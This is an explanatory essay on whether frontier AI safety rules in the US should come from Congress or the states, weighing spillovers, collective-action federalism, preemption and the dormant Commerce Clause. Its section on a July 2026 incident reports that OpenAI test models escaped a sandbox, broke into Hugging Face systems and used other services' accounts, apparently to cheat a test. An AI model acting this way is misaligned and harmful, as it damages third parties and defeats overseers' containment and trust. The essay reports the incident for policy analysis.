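# Should frontier AI safety standards be compulsory across borders? Spillovers, federalism and the case for federal action

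## Spillovers, collective-action problems and who sets frontier AI safety rules today

Frontier AI safety standards are rules about how the developers of the most capable AI models must look for, reduce and report the dangers of those models. Recent American laws and bills apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that probably covers only a handful of developers today, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The rules differ less than the debate about them suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules, from state bills to voluntary company commitments, and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety plan, publish it, assess each model's risks, and take steps to reduce them.

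The harder dispute is over who may impose such duties, and on whom. Companies can promise to follow a standard, a state can require it of anyone doing business there, and Congress can require it nationwide. Compulsory coordination means a common standard that developers or jurisdictions must follow or face legal penalties, whether or not they agreed to it. The usual argument for it begins with effects that cross borders.

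### Three kinds of spillover

A spillover, or externality, is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the firm, state or country that decides on it. The textbook example is smoke drifting over a state line. Frontier AI produces three kinds of spillover, and they do not all need the same remedy.

Some spillovers are harms that cross borders. CSIS recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems. Those systems run in every state and nearly every country, so one Californian company's decision about who could use the model changed the exposure of hospitals and banks in places that had no say in it.

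Competitive pressure, by contrast, spreads through the market. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model gives its rivals three months to sell theirs. States can face the same pressure. In *Does the Logic of Collective Action Explain Federalism Doctrine?* (2014), the law professor Aziz Huq quotes the standard account of how this happens. In that account, if only some states ban bad working conditions, firms in the other states have lower costs and undersell the regulated firms, which eventually threaten to move, putting pressure on their own governments to relax the ban. The feared result is a race to the bottom, in which competing firms or jurisdictions weaken their standards because each is afraid of losing business to a laxer rival.

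American law has faced a similar problem before. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on shipping the products of child labour between states, a decision it reversed in 1941. In *The Collective-Action Constitution* (2024), the constitutional scholar Neil Siegel argues that the 1918 ruling approved a race to the bottom.

Competitive pressure needs more careful treatment than smoke or cyberattacks, because a sale that one firm loses is a sale that another makes, so the pressure is not in itself a loss to society. It becomes one only if it drives standards below the level that everyone would have chosen together, and whether it does is often disputed. Jack Balkin, another constitutional scholar, observes in *The Collective Action Constitution(s)* (2024) that states that favour a national rule will describe a race to the bottom, while states that oppose it will describe healthy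 competition and even a race to the top. Spillovers can also occur without a race to the bottom. Siegel stresses in *Collective Action Federalism and Its Discontents* (2013) that pollution can cross a state line even if no state has relaxed its rules to attract business.

Safety knowledge has positive spillovers. A laboratory that devises and publishes a good test for whether a model can help build a biological weapon pays the whole cost, while its rivals use the result for free. Huq describes the same problem among legislatures. The state that drafts a new kind of law cannot capture all the gains from it, so a calculating state would wait and copy. The danger is that too little knowledge gets produced. Once it exists, it tends to spread without compulsion, and Huq cites evidence that smoking bans, welfare programmes and teacher qualification rules all spread from state to state by imitation.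 Illinois lawmakers likewise modelled their 2026 frontier AI law on those of California and New York, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

### Cooperation problems and coordination problems

A collective-action problem arises when each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. Spillovers are a common cause. The term covers two situations that people often confuse. Jessica Bulman-Pozen, reviewing Siegel's work in *The Administrative State and the Collective-Action Constitution* (2024), calls them cooperation problems and coordination problems.

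In a cooperation problem, each party gains by defecting. The usual model is the prisoners' dilemma. Two prisoners would both do well by staying silent, but each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and get heavier sentences. The same model fits two states deciding whether to impose a safety rule. Suppose each state's rule costs that state 3 and, because the protection crosses the border, benefits each state by 2.

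| | The other state adopts | The other state does not |
|---|---|---|
| **This state adopts** | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| **This state does not** | 2 | 0 |

The entries are this state's net gain. Not adopting is better in both columns, since 2 is more than 1 and 0 is more than −1. Both states therefore decline and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had adopted. A promise to adopt does not help much, because each state would still gain by breaking it. This is why people who see frontier AI as a cooperation problem tend to want penalties.

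A coordination problem lacks that temptation, because everyone wants to share a rule and the difficulty is agreeing on which one. Suppose two states each gain 2 from using the same incident-report form and nothing from using different forms, with an extra 1 for the state whose own form is chosen. Once they have settled on a form, neither gains by breaking away, since its gain would drop from 2 or 3 to nothing. They need a way to choose, which could be a standards body or a model law, but little enforcement.

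Disputes over AI rules mix coordination problems with disagreements about substance. New York's frontier law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline varies with the incident's severity, according to CSIS. If both states would rather share a deadline than keep their own, the difference is a coordination problem. If California's legislators think New York's deadline is too slow for emergencies, or New York's think California's is too lax for ordinary incidents, the states disagree about substance, and aligning the deadlines would not settle that disagreement.

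Siegel's scheme, as Balkin sets it out, distinguishes two kinds of collective-action problem. In some, including coordination problems, every state would consider itself better off if all acted together. In others, which Siegel calls "cost-benefit" problems, common action would benefit some states and harm others, but the gains would exceed the losses. Compulsion in a cost-benefit problem therefore leaves some states worse off. *Restoring Faith in Congress* (2024) quotes Siegel's judgment that almost all multistate collective-action problems in American history have been cost-benefit problems.

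Finding a problem of either sort also doesn't prove that only compulsion will solve it. Under the Articles of Confederation, the weak national arrangement that preceded the US Constitution, states free-rode on one another's contributions to the treasury and the army, as Siegel recounts in *The Theory of Collective Action Federalism* (2011). This was a clear cooperation problem, yet Huq notes that between 1777 and 1783 the states still supplied 53 per cent of the men levied from them, with no federal power to coerce them. That was a shortfall of almost half, but also a good deal of voluntary effort. Huq argues more broadly that the simple two-prisoner model can mislead because states deal with one another repeatedly, differ in size and in what they stand to gain, and sometimes find it worth acting alone.

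### A test for when a state decides badly for the nation

The two-state example gave each state half the benefit of a rule and all of its cost. A more general version allows any division. Suppose that a state is considering a rule that would bring the whole country a benefit B and impose on the whole country a cost C. The state's own residents and companies receive a share b of the benefit and bear a share c of the cost. A state that looks only to its own interests adopts the rule when

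bB > cC

while the nation as a whole gains when

B > C.

The two conditions agree when b and c are equal but can conflict otherwise. Rearranging the first shows that the state adopts the rule when B/C is greater than c/b, whereas the nation should want it whenever B/C is greater than 1. A state that bears a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefit will therefore reject some good rules, while a state in the opposite position will adopt some bad ones.

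Two cases with invented numbers illustrate the two failures. In both, the state gets 12 per cent of the benefit, roughly California's share if protection were spread evenly across the US population. The first state is home to many frontier developers, so it bears half the cost of regulating them. The second hosts few and bears only 5 per cent. Most of the cost falls on developers elsewhere, who want to sell in that state and cannot cheaply build a separate model for it.

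| | State with many developers | State with few developers |
|---|---|---|
| National benefit B | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| National cost C | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| State's share of benefit, b | 12% | 12% |
| State's share of cost, c | 50% | 5% |
| Benefit the state counts, bB | $120 million | $120 million |
| Cost the state counts, cC | $250 million | $75 million |
| State's decision | Refuses | Adopts |
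| Net effect of the rule on the nation | Gain of $500 million | Loss of $500 million |

Spillovers can lead a state to refuse a rule that is good for the nation or to adopt one that is bad for it. Anyone who cites spillovers as a reason for federal action has to say which failure they mean, because that determines whether Congress should require a rule or block one.

If Congress imposed the first rule on everyone, the state with many developers would still lose $130 million, while the rest of the country would gain $630 million. This is a cost-benefit problem in Siegel's sense. The winners could pay that state $130 million in compensation and keep $500 million, but a net gain does not oblige them to, so the state has good reason to fight the rule in Congress. In the second case, the state gains $45 million and everyone else loses $545 million.

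Data on the actual shares are scarce. The closest thing to an estimate comes from state lawmakers, who, according to WTOP News, say California, New York and Illinois have roughly 20 per cent of the American population and 40 per cent of the US AI market. If those figures stood in for b and c, the three states acting together would adopt a rule only when its benefits were more than double its costs. All three have passed frontier laws. Their legislators may think the benefits are that large, which is a reasonable view of laws that mainly require disclosure. Or market share may be a poor guide to who bears the cost, since it measures where customers are, and a developer can spread compliance costs over customers everywhere.

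Balkin gives several reasons why the payoffs in collective-action arguments are hard to measure. States exaggerate the costs of policies they dislike and the benefits of policies they like. Some harms, such as damage to a way of life, can't be converted into dollars. A state government may speak for its local elites and undercount everyone else. The national rule may also go well beyond what the spillover justifies. If the benefit in the first case were $400 million instead of $1 billion, the state's refusal would be right for the nation as well, but an outside observer could not tell the two refusals apart. Balkin says that compelling states to cooperate in such a case amounts to a cartel that benefits some states at the expense of others. The test is useful for showing which way a state's incentives lean, but it cannot show whether a particular AI rule is worth having, and for rules against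 catastrophes that have not happened, B is mostly guesswork.

The same inequality applies to countries and companies. A company has a strong incentive to test too little, because it pays nearly all the cost of its own testing but could lose no more than it was worth if its model caused a catastrophe.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Congress can correct either failure directly through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. As David Rubenstein notes in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025), the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law, so states are largely free to write their own AI rules as long as Congress passes nothing.

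Biometric Update's *AI regulation set to become US midterm battleground* distinguishes between a federal floor, which states can build on, and a federal ceiling, which blocks them from going further. If a federal law required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a state could require reports within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. A state deadline of ten days would make no difference in either case, because developers would still have to report to the federal government within 72 hours.

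A federal floor applies even in a state that refuses to adopt a good rule, but it doesn't stop a state from adopting a bad one. A ceiling addresses both problems because the federal duties apply in every state and no state may go beyond them. However, if Congress sets the ceiling too low, states can't make up the difference.

### The position in December 2026

No federal statute yet sets safety rules for frontier models, but three states have them. California and New York signed theirs in 2025 and Illinois followed in July 2026, although most of the Illinois duties start only in January 2028, according to National Law Review. The heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,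 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create federal duties for developers above the 10^26 line. Trahan is now reworking the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Trump also keeps the veto until January 2029, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes. Lawmakers have not agreed whether a federal law should displace the state ones, AP reported on 4 December. The European Union already has binding rules, and CSIS judges that they cover more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

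## The case for compulsory federal safety standards

The argument for a compulsory federal standard has four steps.

1. A frontier model built in one state can harm people in all the others.
2. A state government answers to its own voters, so it gives little weight to harm that lands elsewhere.
3. Neither states nor companies can reliably hold one another to a promise to be careful.
4. The rule should therefore come from a government whose voters include everyone likely to be harmed, which in the United States means the federal government.

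The second step can hold even if Californian lawmakers care a good deal about people in Ohio, because Ohioans can't vote them out, and the developers who would pay for a strict rule have their offices and many of their employees in California.

The fourth step rests on a principle that Huq quotes from Siegel and his co-author Robert Cooter, a law and economics scholar at Berkeley. They would give a power to the "smallest unit of government that internalizes the effects" of using it, meaning the smallest one whose people bear the costs and enjoy the benefits. States would therefore keep control of matters whose effects stay within one state. For harms that also cross national borders, the same principle implies that even the federal government is too small a unit, and a federal law alone can't solve that problem.

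### Why the states can't simply agree

States could in principle bind one another on frontier AI through an interstate compact, which is a contract between states. In *A Collective-Action Theory of the Constitution's Federal Structure* (2024), Siegel expects little from compacts because many officials within each state must approve them, every participating state must agree to the same text, and, on his reading of the Constitution, they presumptively need the consent of Congress as well. He counts only around 200 in existence, usually with few members. He and Cooter put the chance of agreement near zero once more than about ten states must all consent.

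Suppose each of the 50 states independently has the same chance of favouring a safety rule. A compact covering the whole country needs all 50. A bill in the Senate usually needs 60 votes, which is 30 states if each state's two senators vote together. The rule is therefore more likely to get enough support in the Senate than to become a nationwide compact.

| Chance that each state favours the rule | All 50 favour it | At least 30 of 50 favour it |
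|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1 in 200 | almost certain |
| 70% | about 1 in 56 million | 95% |
| 50% | about 1 in a quadrillion | 10% |

Real states don't decide independently, so unanimity is more likely than the middle column suggests. A compact might also need far fewer members, since a handful of states host most frontier developers. Huq thinks the ten-state estimate is too pessimistic because states often cooperate voluntarily. Still, the top two rows show why the framers preferred majority rule for national problems. It stops a few holdouts from blocking something most states want. But when the country is evenly split, as in the bottom row, the law will usually fail under majority rule too.

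Companies have the same problem, because the accord that the leading AI firms signed in September is voluntary and a signatory that sees a rival pulling ahead can abandon it without penalty. The four-step argument requires only that rivalry gives developers some incentive to do so and that nobody can enforce the accord. How strong that incentive is depends on the models and evidence on racing.

### The constitutional argument

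Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, so the policy argument also has to be made as a legal one. The most developed legal version is collective-action federalism, which holds that Congress and the courts should read those powers as powers to solve problems that states cannot solve by acting separately. Cooter and Siegel set out the theory in a 2010 article, and Siegel extended it to the rest of the Constitution in his 2024 book.

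Collective action federalism starts with the failures of the 1780s. Under the Articles of Confederation, according to *The Theory of Collective Action Federalism*, states discriminated against one another's trade and avoided contributing their share of money and troops. Congress lacked the power to stop them. James Madison, listing the system's defects, complained of a "want of concert in matters where common interest requires it".

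The delegates to the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 worked from the Virginia Plan. Its sixth resolution, as sent to the Committee of Detail, would have let Congress legislate for the general interests of the Union, in cases "to which the States are separately incompetent" (those the states could not handle individually), and in cases where separate state laws might disturb national harmony. Ten days later the committee returned with a list of specific powers, close to what is now Article I, Section 8, and the Convention accepted it without discussion. Siegel infers that the delegates saw the list as a detailed version of the resolution.

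Most of the powers listed in Section 8 fit the spillover argument. If one state paid for an army, a postal network or a patent system, its neighbours would share the benefit, so Section 8 lets Congress tax for these things and provide them. The clauses on commerce, bankruptcy and money protect a national market that disputes between states could wreck.

The history is open to doubt. Scholars who reject Siegel's inference maintain that the framers expressly denied that the list of enumerated powers covered every matter on which the separate states were incompetent. The law professor Ilya Somin, reviewing Cooter and Siegel's article for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, asks why anyone would enumerate seventeen powers instead of writing a single "Collective Action Clause". Huq adds that the framers had learned about cooperation from David Hume, who thought it normal and its failure an aberration,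 so reading modern economics into Madison's notes risks anachronism. These are serious objections to a claim about original meaning, but they don't affect the economic argument about who should regulate a spillover.

The theory matters most for the commerce power, Congress's authority to regulate commerce with foreign nations and "among the several States". The Supreme Court generally asks whether the regulated activity is economic. Siegel would ask whether it creates a collective-action problem for two or more states, and he thinks this test explains the Court's decisions better than the Court's own test does. In 1995 the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, and in 2005 it upheld federal power over marijuana that Californians grew for medical use under state law. On Siegel's account, a state that tolerates guns near its schools doesn't make another state's ban harder to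 enforce, but marijuana grown in California can end up in Arizona.

The theory also covers states that simply disagree. Southern states in 1964 wanted segregation and were not forced into it by a race to the bottom. *The Collective-Action Constitution* still defends the Civil Rights Act, on the ground that their hotels and restaurants obstructed travel by Black Americans from other states. This is a cost-benefit problem in Siegel's sense, and he would let Congress settle it even though the dissenting states lose. The theory would therefore let Congress regulate frontier AI even if a state considers that a mistake, provided that the state's choice does enough damage outside its borders.

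Siegel's approach has never been the law. In 2012 four justices cited a "collective-action impasse" among the states to defend the Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance. Four others replied that the Constitution contains "no whatever-it-takes-to-solve-a-national-problem power", and five justices in all concluded that Congress could not use the commerce power to make people buy something. That ruling is less of an obstacle to a frontier AI law than it was to the insurance requirement, because a developer is already in the market that Congress would be regulating.

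Federal standards for frontier developers probably don't need Siegel's theory to survive in court. As Somin notes in his Jotwell review, the Court already allows Congress nearly unlimited power over economic activity, and building and selling AI models is economic activity. The theory is more useful as advice to legislators about when to use that power. Siegel also points out that Congress can enforce commerce regulations with very large fines and criminal prosecution. A tax, by contrast, must leave people a reasonable choice to pay it and carry on. The commerce power is therefore the natural basis for rules that developers must follow.

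### Which AI risks cross state lines

Almost everything has some effect on people in other states, so a theory of spillovers needs a way to exclude trivial effects. Siegel proposes three restrictions for commerce-power cases. First, only material effects should count, which rules out distress at how people elsewhere behave. Second, the spillover must be significant, and the federal law must do something meaningful about it. Third, Congress should have a plausible theory of the problem and some evidence for it, though a stronger theory needs less evidence.

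The risk of cyberattack easily meets the test for compulsory federal standards. The Mythos case showed that one company's release decision can affect users of common software everywhere. The harm is material, and the evidence for it now goes beyond laboratory tests.

The theory is even stronger for biological misuse, meaning the use of a model to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen, because infections cross state lines and no state can protect itself alone. Bulman-Pozen lists future pandemics among the problems that Siegel assigns to the federal government. The evidence is much thinner, since there is no known outbreak of this kind, but on Siegel's sliding scale a strong theory can make up for thin evidence. The requirement that the law do something meaningful is harder to meet, since a rule on American developers helps less if an attacker can get the same assistance from a model built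 abroad.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways they can't readily stop. With internet access, such a system could act outside its developer's state without help from anyone there. In early 2026 the evidence for this risk was mostly experiments and arguments, but by August there was also a real case.

Other AI harms fit the spillover argument poorly. If an employer in Illinois uses a biased hiring tool, or a chatbot gives a Texan bad medical advice, most of the damage falls in the state where the tool is used, and that state's legislature answers to the victims. Texas voters' dislike of what a Californian laboratory is building would not help the argument either, because it is a psychological spillover, which Siegel excludes on the grounds that admitting it would let Congress regulate anything. A federal takeover of AI law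 in general would need some other justification.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The models, working as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, got around the controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. They were apparently looking for answers to the test.

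Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion carried out entirely by an autonomous system, which had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it did not yet know whose models were responsible for the intrusion. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own, and it later added that they had used accounts on four other services during the episode. Hugging Face wrote its account without OpenAI's help, and the two companies agree that no person directed the attack.

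The episode looks much like a standard spillover. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran this internal test without the protections it puts around its products. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT setup could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had thus left out effective precautions that were available, and another company bore part of the harm.

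OpenAI also suffered a setback. It paused one stage of training for models it planned to release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, at what it called significant cost. A developer's own interests do make it somewhat cautious. In this case, most of that caution came after the damage, although one internal team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May.

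The incident also suggests that a standard should cover models before they are released. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law that took effect only when a company put a model on sale would not have covered it. A developer might object that a prototype it never sells isn't commerce. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1942 from a farmer who exceeded his federal wheat quota but fed the extra wheat to his family and livestock, because home-grown wheat could still undercut the quota. Siegel's approach covers the prototype more directly, because the prototype's effects crossed state lines.

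Some experts think the headlines misdescribed the event. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denied that the agent had "gone rogue" and said it had cheated at a task. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion on either description, so the spillover argument doesn't depend on who is right. The choice of remedy may, because stronger containment would deal with an agent that cheats at a test but wouldn't be enough for one that resists its developers.

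The incident is weaker evidence for federal action in particular than it first appears. OpenAI is based in California and Hugging Face in New York, and the governors of both states signed frontier AI laws in 2025. The harm crossed a state line, which shows that the first step of the argument is sound. But it did not come from a state that had refused to regulate, so it is little evidence of whether states neglect harm to outsiders.

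Congress reacted quickly, but its first response fits the case badly. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. They would also have to report certain serious events, but only those outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July intrusion began inside a structured test, so the reporting duty might well not have applied to it. The mismatch arose because the draft was dated three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public. Under Siegel's second restriction, a reporting rule with that gap would be hard to defend as a meaningful response to this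 spillover.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Huq calls the logic of collective action "wantonly promiscuous" because scholars use it to defend opposite conclusions. Some argue that courts should let Congress act for the 50 states because the states can't coordinate, while others argue that courts should protect the states from Congress because they can't coordinate to defend themselves there. Huq argues that this happens because collective action covers many situations with different outcomes, of which the prisoners' dilemma is only one. The existence of a spillover therefore doesn't determine which government should deal with it.

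This objection has force for AI, because a lax state can impose harm on other states and a strict one can impose costs on them, and each side will call its own case a collective-action problem. But Huq aims his criticism mainly at judges. He concludes that courts may have good reason to stay out of disputes over federal and state power, which would leave Congress with more freedom to regulate AI. Under his argument, though, supporters of federal standards can't conclude that Congress must act just because a problem crosses state lines. They have to show that the spillover is large, that states are handling it badly and that Congress would do better.

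Somin made the second of those points during the fight over health insurance. He argued that if requiring people to buy insurance is as beneficial as its supporters claim, any state can adopt the requirement and enjoy the benefits, so Congress has no collective-action problem to solve. The same argument could be made against a federal AI law, since California, New York and Illinois have all legislated without being compelled to.

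After Massachusetts adopted its health insurance reform alone, people from other states continued to receive millions of dollars' worth of uncompensated care in its hospitals, according to evidence submitted to the Supreme Court and cited by Siegel. The state could adopt the reform, but part of the benefit went to people elsewhere. Whether Somin's argument works therefore depends on the rule. If a state forbids its own hospitals to use an untested model, its own patients get nearly all the protection, so it has good reason to act alone. If it requires a developer to run months of extra tests before training a more powerful model, the whole country is protected, but much of the cost stays with the state that hosts the developer.

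Existing state laws mainly require disclosure, which costs developers little. This is consistent with Siegel's theory, under which we would expect states to pass cheap rules and avoid expensive ones. But legislators who thought the expensive rules were a bad idea would do the same, so we can't tell from these laws whether Siegel or Somin is right.

Siegel also replies that Congress need not first show that all the states have tried and failed to adopt a policy. In *What Collective Action Federalism Is and Is Not* (2011), he suggests that courts ask whether Congress had a "reasonable basis" for believing that its law would ease a significant problem involving two or more states. Under this test, a court should uphold the law if reasonable people could disagree about whether the problem exists, how serious it is and whether the law would help.

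His wording of the test has varied. In 2013 he distinguished it from ordinary rational-basis review, which he thought so lenient that even the ban on guns near schools might pass. But *The Collective-Action Constitution* (2024) says it "suffices for Congress to rationally conclude" that the states face the problem. A frontier AI law aimed at cyberattack would probably satisfy either version, given what happened in July. A law aimed at a danger that nobody has yet observed would rest more heavily on theory, so the choice of wording could affect whether it passes. Both versions concern when a court should defer to Congress, not whether the law is wise.

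Somin's most awkward point for the federal case, in his Jotwell review, is that Congress can create collective-action problems too. The federal wheat quotas that the Supreme Court upheld in 1942 solved such a problem for farming states, none of which could raise prices by itself. But they also raised food prices during the Depression for millions of consumers, who were too scattered to organise against the quotas. No single state could have imposed that cartel on the country. The equivalent for AI would be a federal standard that the largest developers helped to write and only they could afford to meet. Each smaller rival or customer would then have little reason to spend money on getting it repealed.

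Federal power can also be abused in ways unrelated to economics. The law professor Richard Re (2024), in *What is the “Collective-Action Constitution”?*, points out that the framers also worried about too much collective action, such as a demagogue taking over the whole government. An official with authority to shut down any powerful model in the country could use it to stop a dangerous one, but could just as easily use it to punish a company for its politics. That risk is a reason to include court review and narrow triggers in a federal statute, and perhaps to leave some authority with the states.

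### What if Congress can't act?

The four-step argument compares actual states with an idealized Congress. Huq makes the comparison fairer by counting the obstacles a federal bill faces. It must pass the House and the Senate, then either avoid a veto or win a two-thirds majority in each house to override one. Committees and Senate procedure can also block it. The bills that survive are not necessarily the ones the country most needs.

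Siegel doesn't dispute this. Re quotes his admission that Congress "is often not up to the task" and that its inaction is "probably the single-greatest defect of the Constitution in modern America". Siegel wants to reform Congress, in particular by curbing the filibuster, which creates the Senate's 60-vote requirement. Until then, he accepts presidential action and generous court readings of old statutes as second-best substitutes, but warns that both have much less democratic legitimacy.

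Those substitutes look unpromising for AI. As Bulman-Pozen observes, federal agencies have done most of the practical work on problems such as air pollution that crosses state lines, often jointly with the states, and the Supreme Court has been cutting back what agencies may do. In 2022 it limited the regulation of carbon emissions under the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency takes a very consequential step. In 2024 it ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. An agency that tried to build a frontier AI regime out of an older law would risk similar limits. Congress would have to grant the authority explicitly, and broadly enough to last, because a statute that fixed today's tests in detail would soon be out of date.

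If the spillovers are as large as supporters think, a good federal law would still be better than a patchwork of state laws, and gridlock in Congress is a reason to try harder to pass one. But gridlock does refute the claim that states should hold back in the meantime. A state that adopts a decent rule gives some protection to people outside its borders, and the spillover theory provides no reason to stop it.

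State action may even lead Congress to pass a federal law. Huq notes that state rules can push Congress past its usual obstacles by giving the affected industries a reason to lobby for a single federal law instead. Three states now have frontier AI statutes, so AI companies have that reason. But a company lobbying to escape three state laws has a different goal from a legislator trying to stop harm from crossing state lines, and a bill that satisfies the company could require less than the states already do.

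## The case for a single national rule to stop states binding one another

Some opponents of state AI laws agree that spillovers are the central problem, but they worry about spillovers from the laws themselves. They think one state's rule can bind people in the other 49 because of how companies make AI models. They fear that a state will adopt a bad rule because most of the burden falls on people elsewhere.

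### Developers train a model once

Kevin Frazier, who works on AI law at the University of Texas, made this case to a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) by comparing AI models with pork. California bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in conditions it considers cruel, and the Supreme Court let that law stand in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). A farmer in another state who wants to sell there can build new pens for some of the herd and raise the rest as before.

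A developer can't divide a frontier model by state. It trains one model on an enormous body of data, often for several months, and then sells access to that model everywhere. In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Frazier calls training one model for the Bay Area and another for everyone else a "billion dollar undertaking", and says no laboratory could afford 50 runs for 50 states. If California dictates how developers train, it changes the model that people in Ohio use, and if the rule takes time to meet, Ohioans wait longer for it. Frazier would therefore have Congress govern the development of frontier models and leave their use to the states, which could, for example, punish deceptive practices or set standards for what their own agencies buy.

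He reads the Constitution as barring states from regulating frontier models even if Congress does nothing. His testimony cites Cooter and Siegel's 2010 article on collective-action federalism to support federal control over matters of national stability. People who want Congress to require safety standards rely on the same article, which is the pattern Huq complained of.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, spoke at the same hearing. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, objected to "Sacramento and Albany" setting AI policy for the whole country. He mainly criticised the idea of states as laboratories, in which one state tries a policy and the others watch what happens. If every developer has to follow the strictest state's rule nationwide, no other state can try a looser one for comparison. He also argued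 that state officials lack the technical staff and classified intelligence available to federal officials. He wanted Congress to displace state rules on frontier laboratories and models, and was open to light federal rules on transparency or liability.

Frazier's 50 training runs and Thierer's single dominant state are different problems, and a developer would rarely face both at once. If state rules differ only in strictness, the developer trains one model to meet the strictest rule and sells it everywhere. It would need separate models only if the rules contradicted each other, for instance if one state required developers to remove virology papers from training data and another forbade it. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no such contradictions, so Thierer's problem is more realistic.

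### Which state rules affect everyone

Many possible state requirements don't affect the training run. A developer can publish a safety plan or report an incident without altering the model. It can also add instructions and filters after training and vary them by location. When xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, it said that compliance would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" its model Grok, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*. The means it listed included extra guardrails, which a company could in principle apply only in Colorado.

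The train-once argument is strong against a narrower group of laws, such as those that prescribe what goes into the training data or require months of testing before training can continue. But the benefits of these laws cross state lines too. If California makes a developer remove a model's ability to help with pathogens, Ohioans are safer as well. Frazier and Thierer's claim that states will over-regulate therefore depends on outsiders bearing a larger share of the costs than of the benefits, which is plausible for a state with few developers but less so for California.

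Frazier also objects, whatever these shares are, that people should not live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. This applies even to a good Californian rule. It also applies when California fails to act and the harms reach other states, which is what worries those who want compulsory federal standards. A federal safety law would meet the objection in both cases, while a federal ban on state laws with nothing in their place would meet it for the rules but not for the harms.

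### What the dormant Commerce Clause forbids

Opponents of a state law can also challenge it in court without waiting for Congress. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts have long inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this the dormant Commerce Clause.

The firmest limit on states is the ban on discrimination, which stops a state from favouring its own businesses over outsiders. In 1976, for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a Mississippi rule that kept out milk from any state that would not accept Mississippi's.

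Courts apply a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) to state laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Under that test, a judge strikes down a law only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

Litigants have also relied on a supposed ban on extraterritorial laws, meaning those that in practice control business outside the state. The train-once argument has its closest precedent in one of these cases, *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*. *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that a federal district court struck down a New York law on adult material online. Website owners at the time could not tell New Yorkers from other visitors, so obeying the law meant changing the site for the whole country.

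*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* removed most of the ban on states regulating conduct beyond their borders. The producers argued that California's law reshaped a nationally integrated industry, but the Court held that effects outside a state do not by themselves make its law invalid. Challengers can still attack a law that directly regulates dealings with no connection to the state. They can also still use the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, because six of the nine justices wanted to keep it. The producers lost under that test too.

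This weakens Frazier's contrast as a legal argument. He reads the decision as tolerating the pork law because it did not force farmers to change their whole production process. But the producers had complained that it would do just that across the industry, partly because the meat from one pig ends up in many states. The remaining difference is that a second training run costs much more than a second pig pen, and courts would weigh that cost under *Pike*.

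The table applies each part to two kinds of law. One requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The other bars them from offering a model in the state unless they have built a prescribed safeguard into its training.

| | Transparency law | Law on how developers train |
|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | Safe if it covers all developers alike | Safe on the same condition |
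| ***Pike* balancing** | Probably safe, because the burden is mostly paperwork | Uncertain, because the burden is heavy and national |
| **Extraterritorial reach** | Probably safe, because a developer can publish the same plan everywhere | Probably safe if it covers only models offered in the state, and weaker if it reaches others |

The *Pike* test can undervalue state safety rules because a judge compares the burden on the whole country's commerce with the benefits inside the state. If a state with 12 per cent of the population passes a rule that protects everyone equally, about 88 per cent of the protection falls outside the comparison. A rule that is good for the nation could fare badly in court, although the state has a good deal of room because the burden must be "clearly excessive" for the rule to fail.

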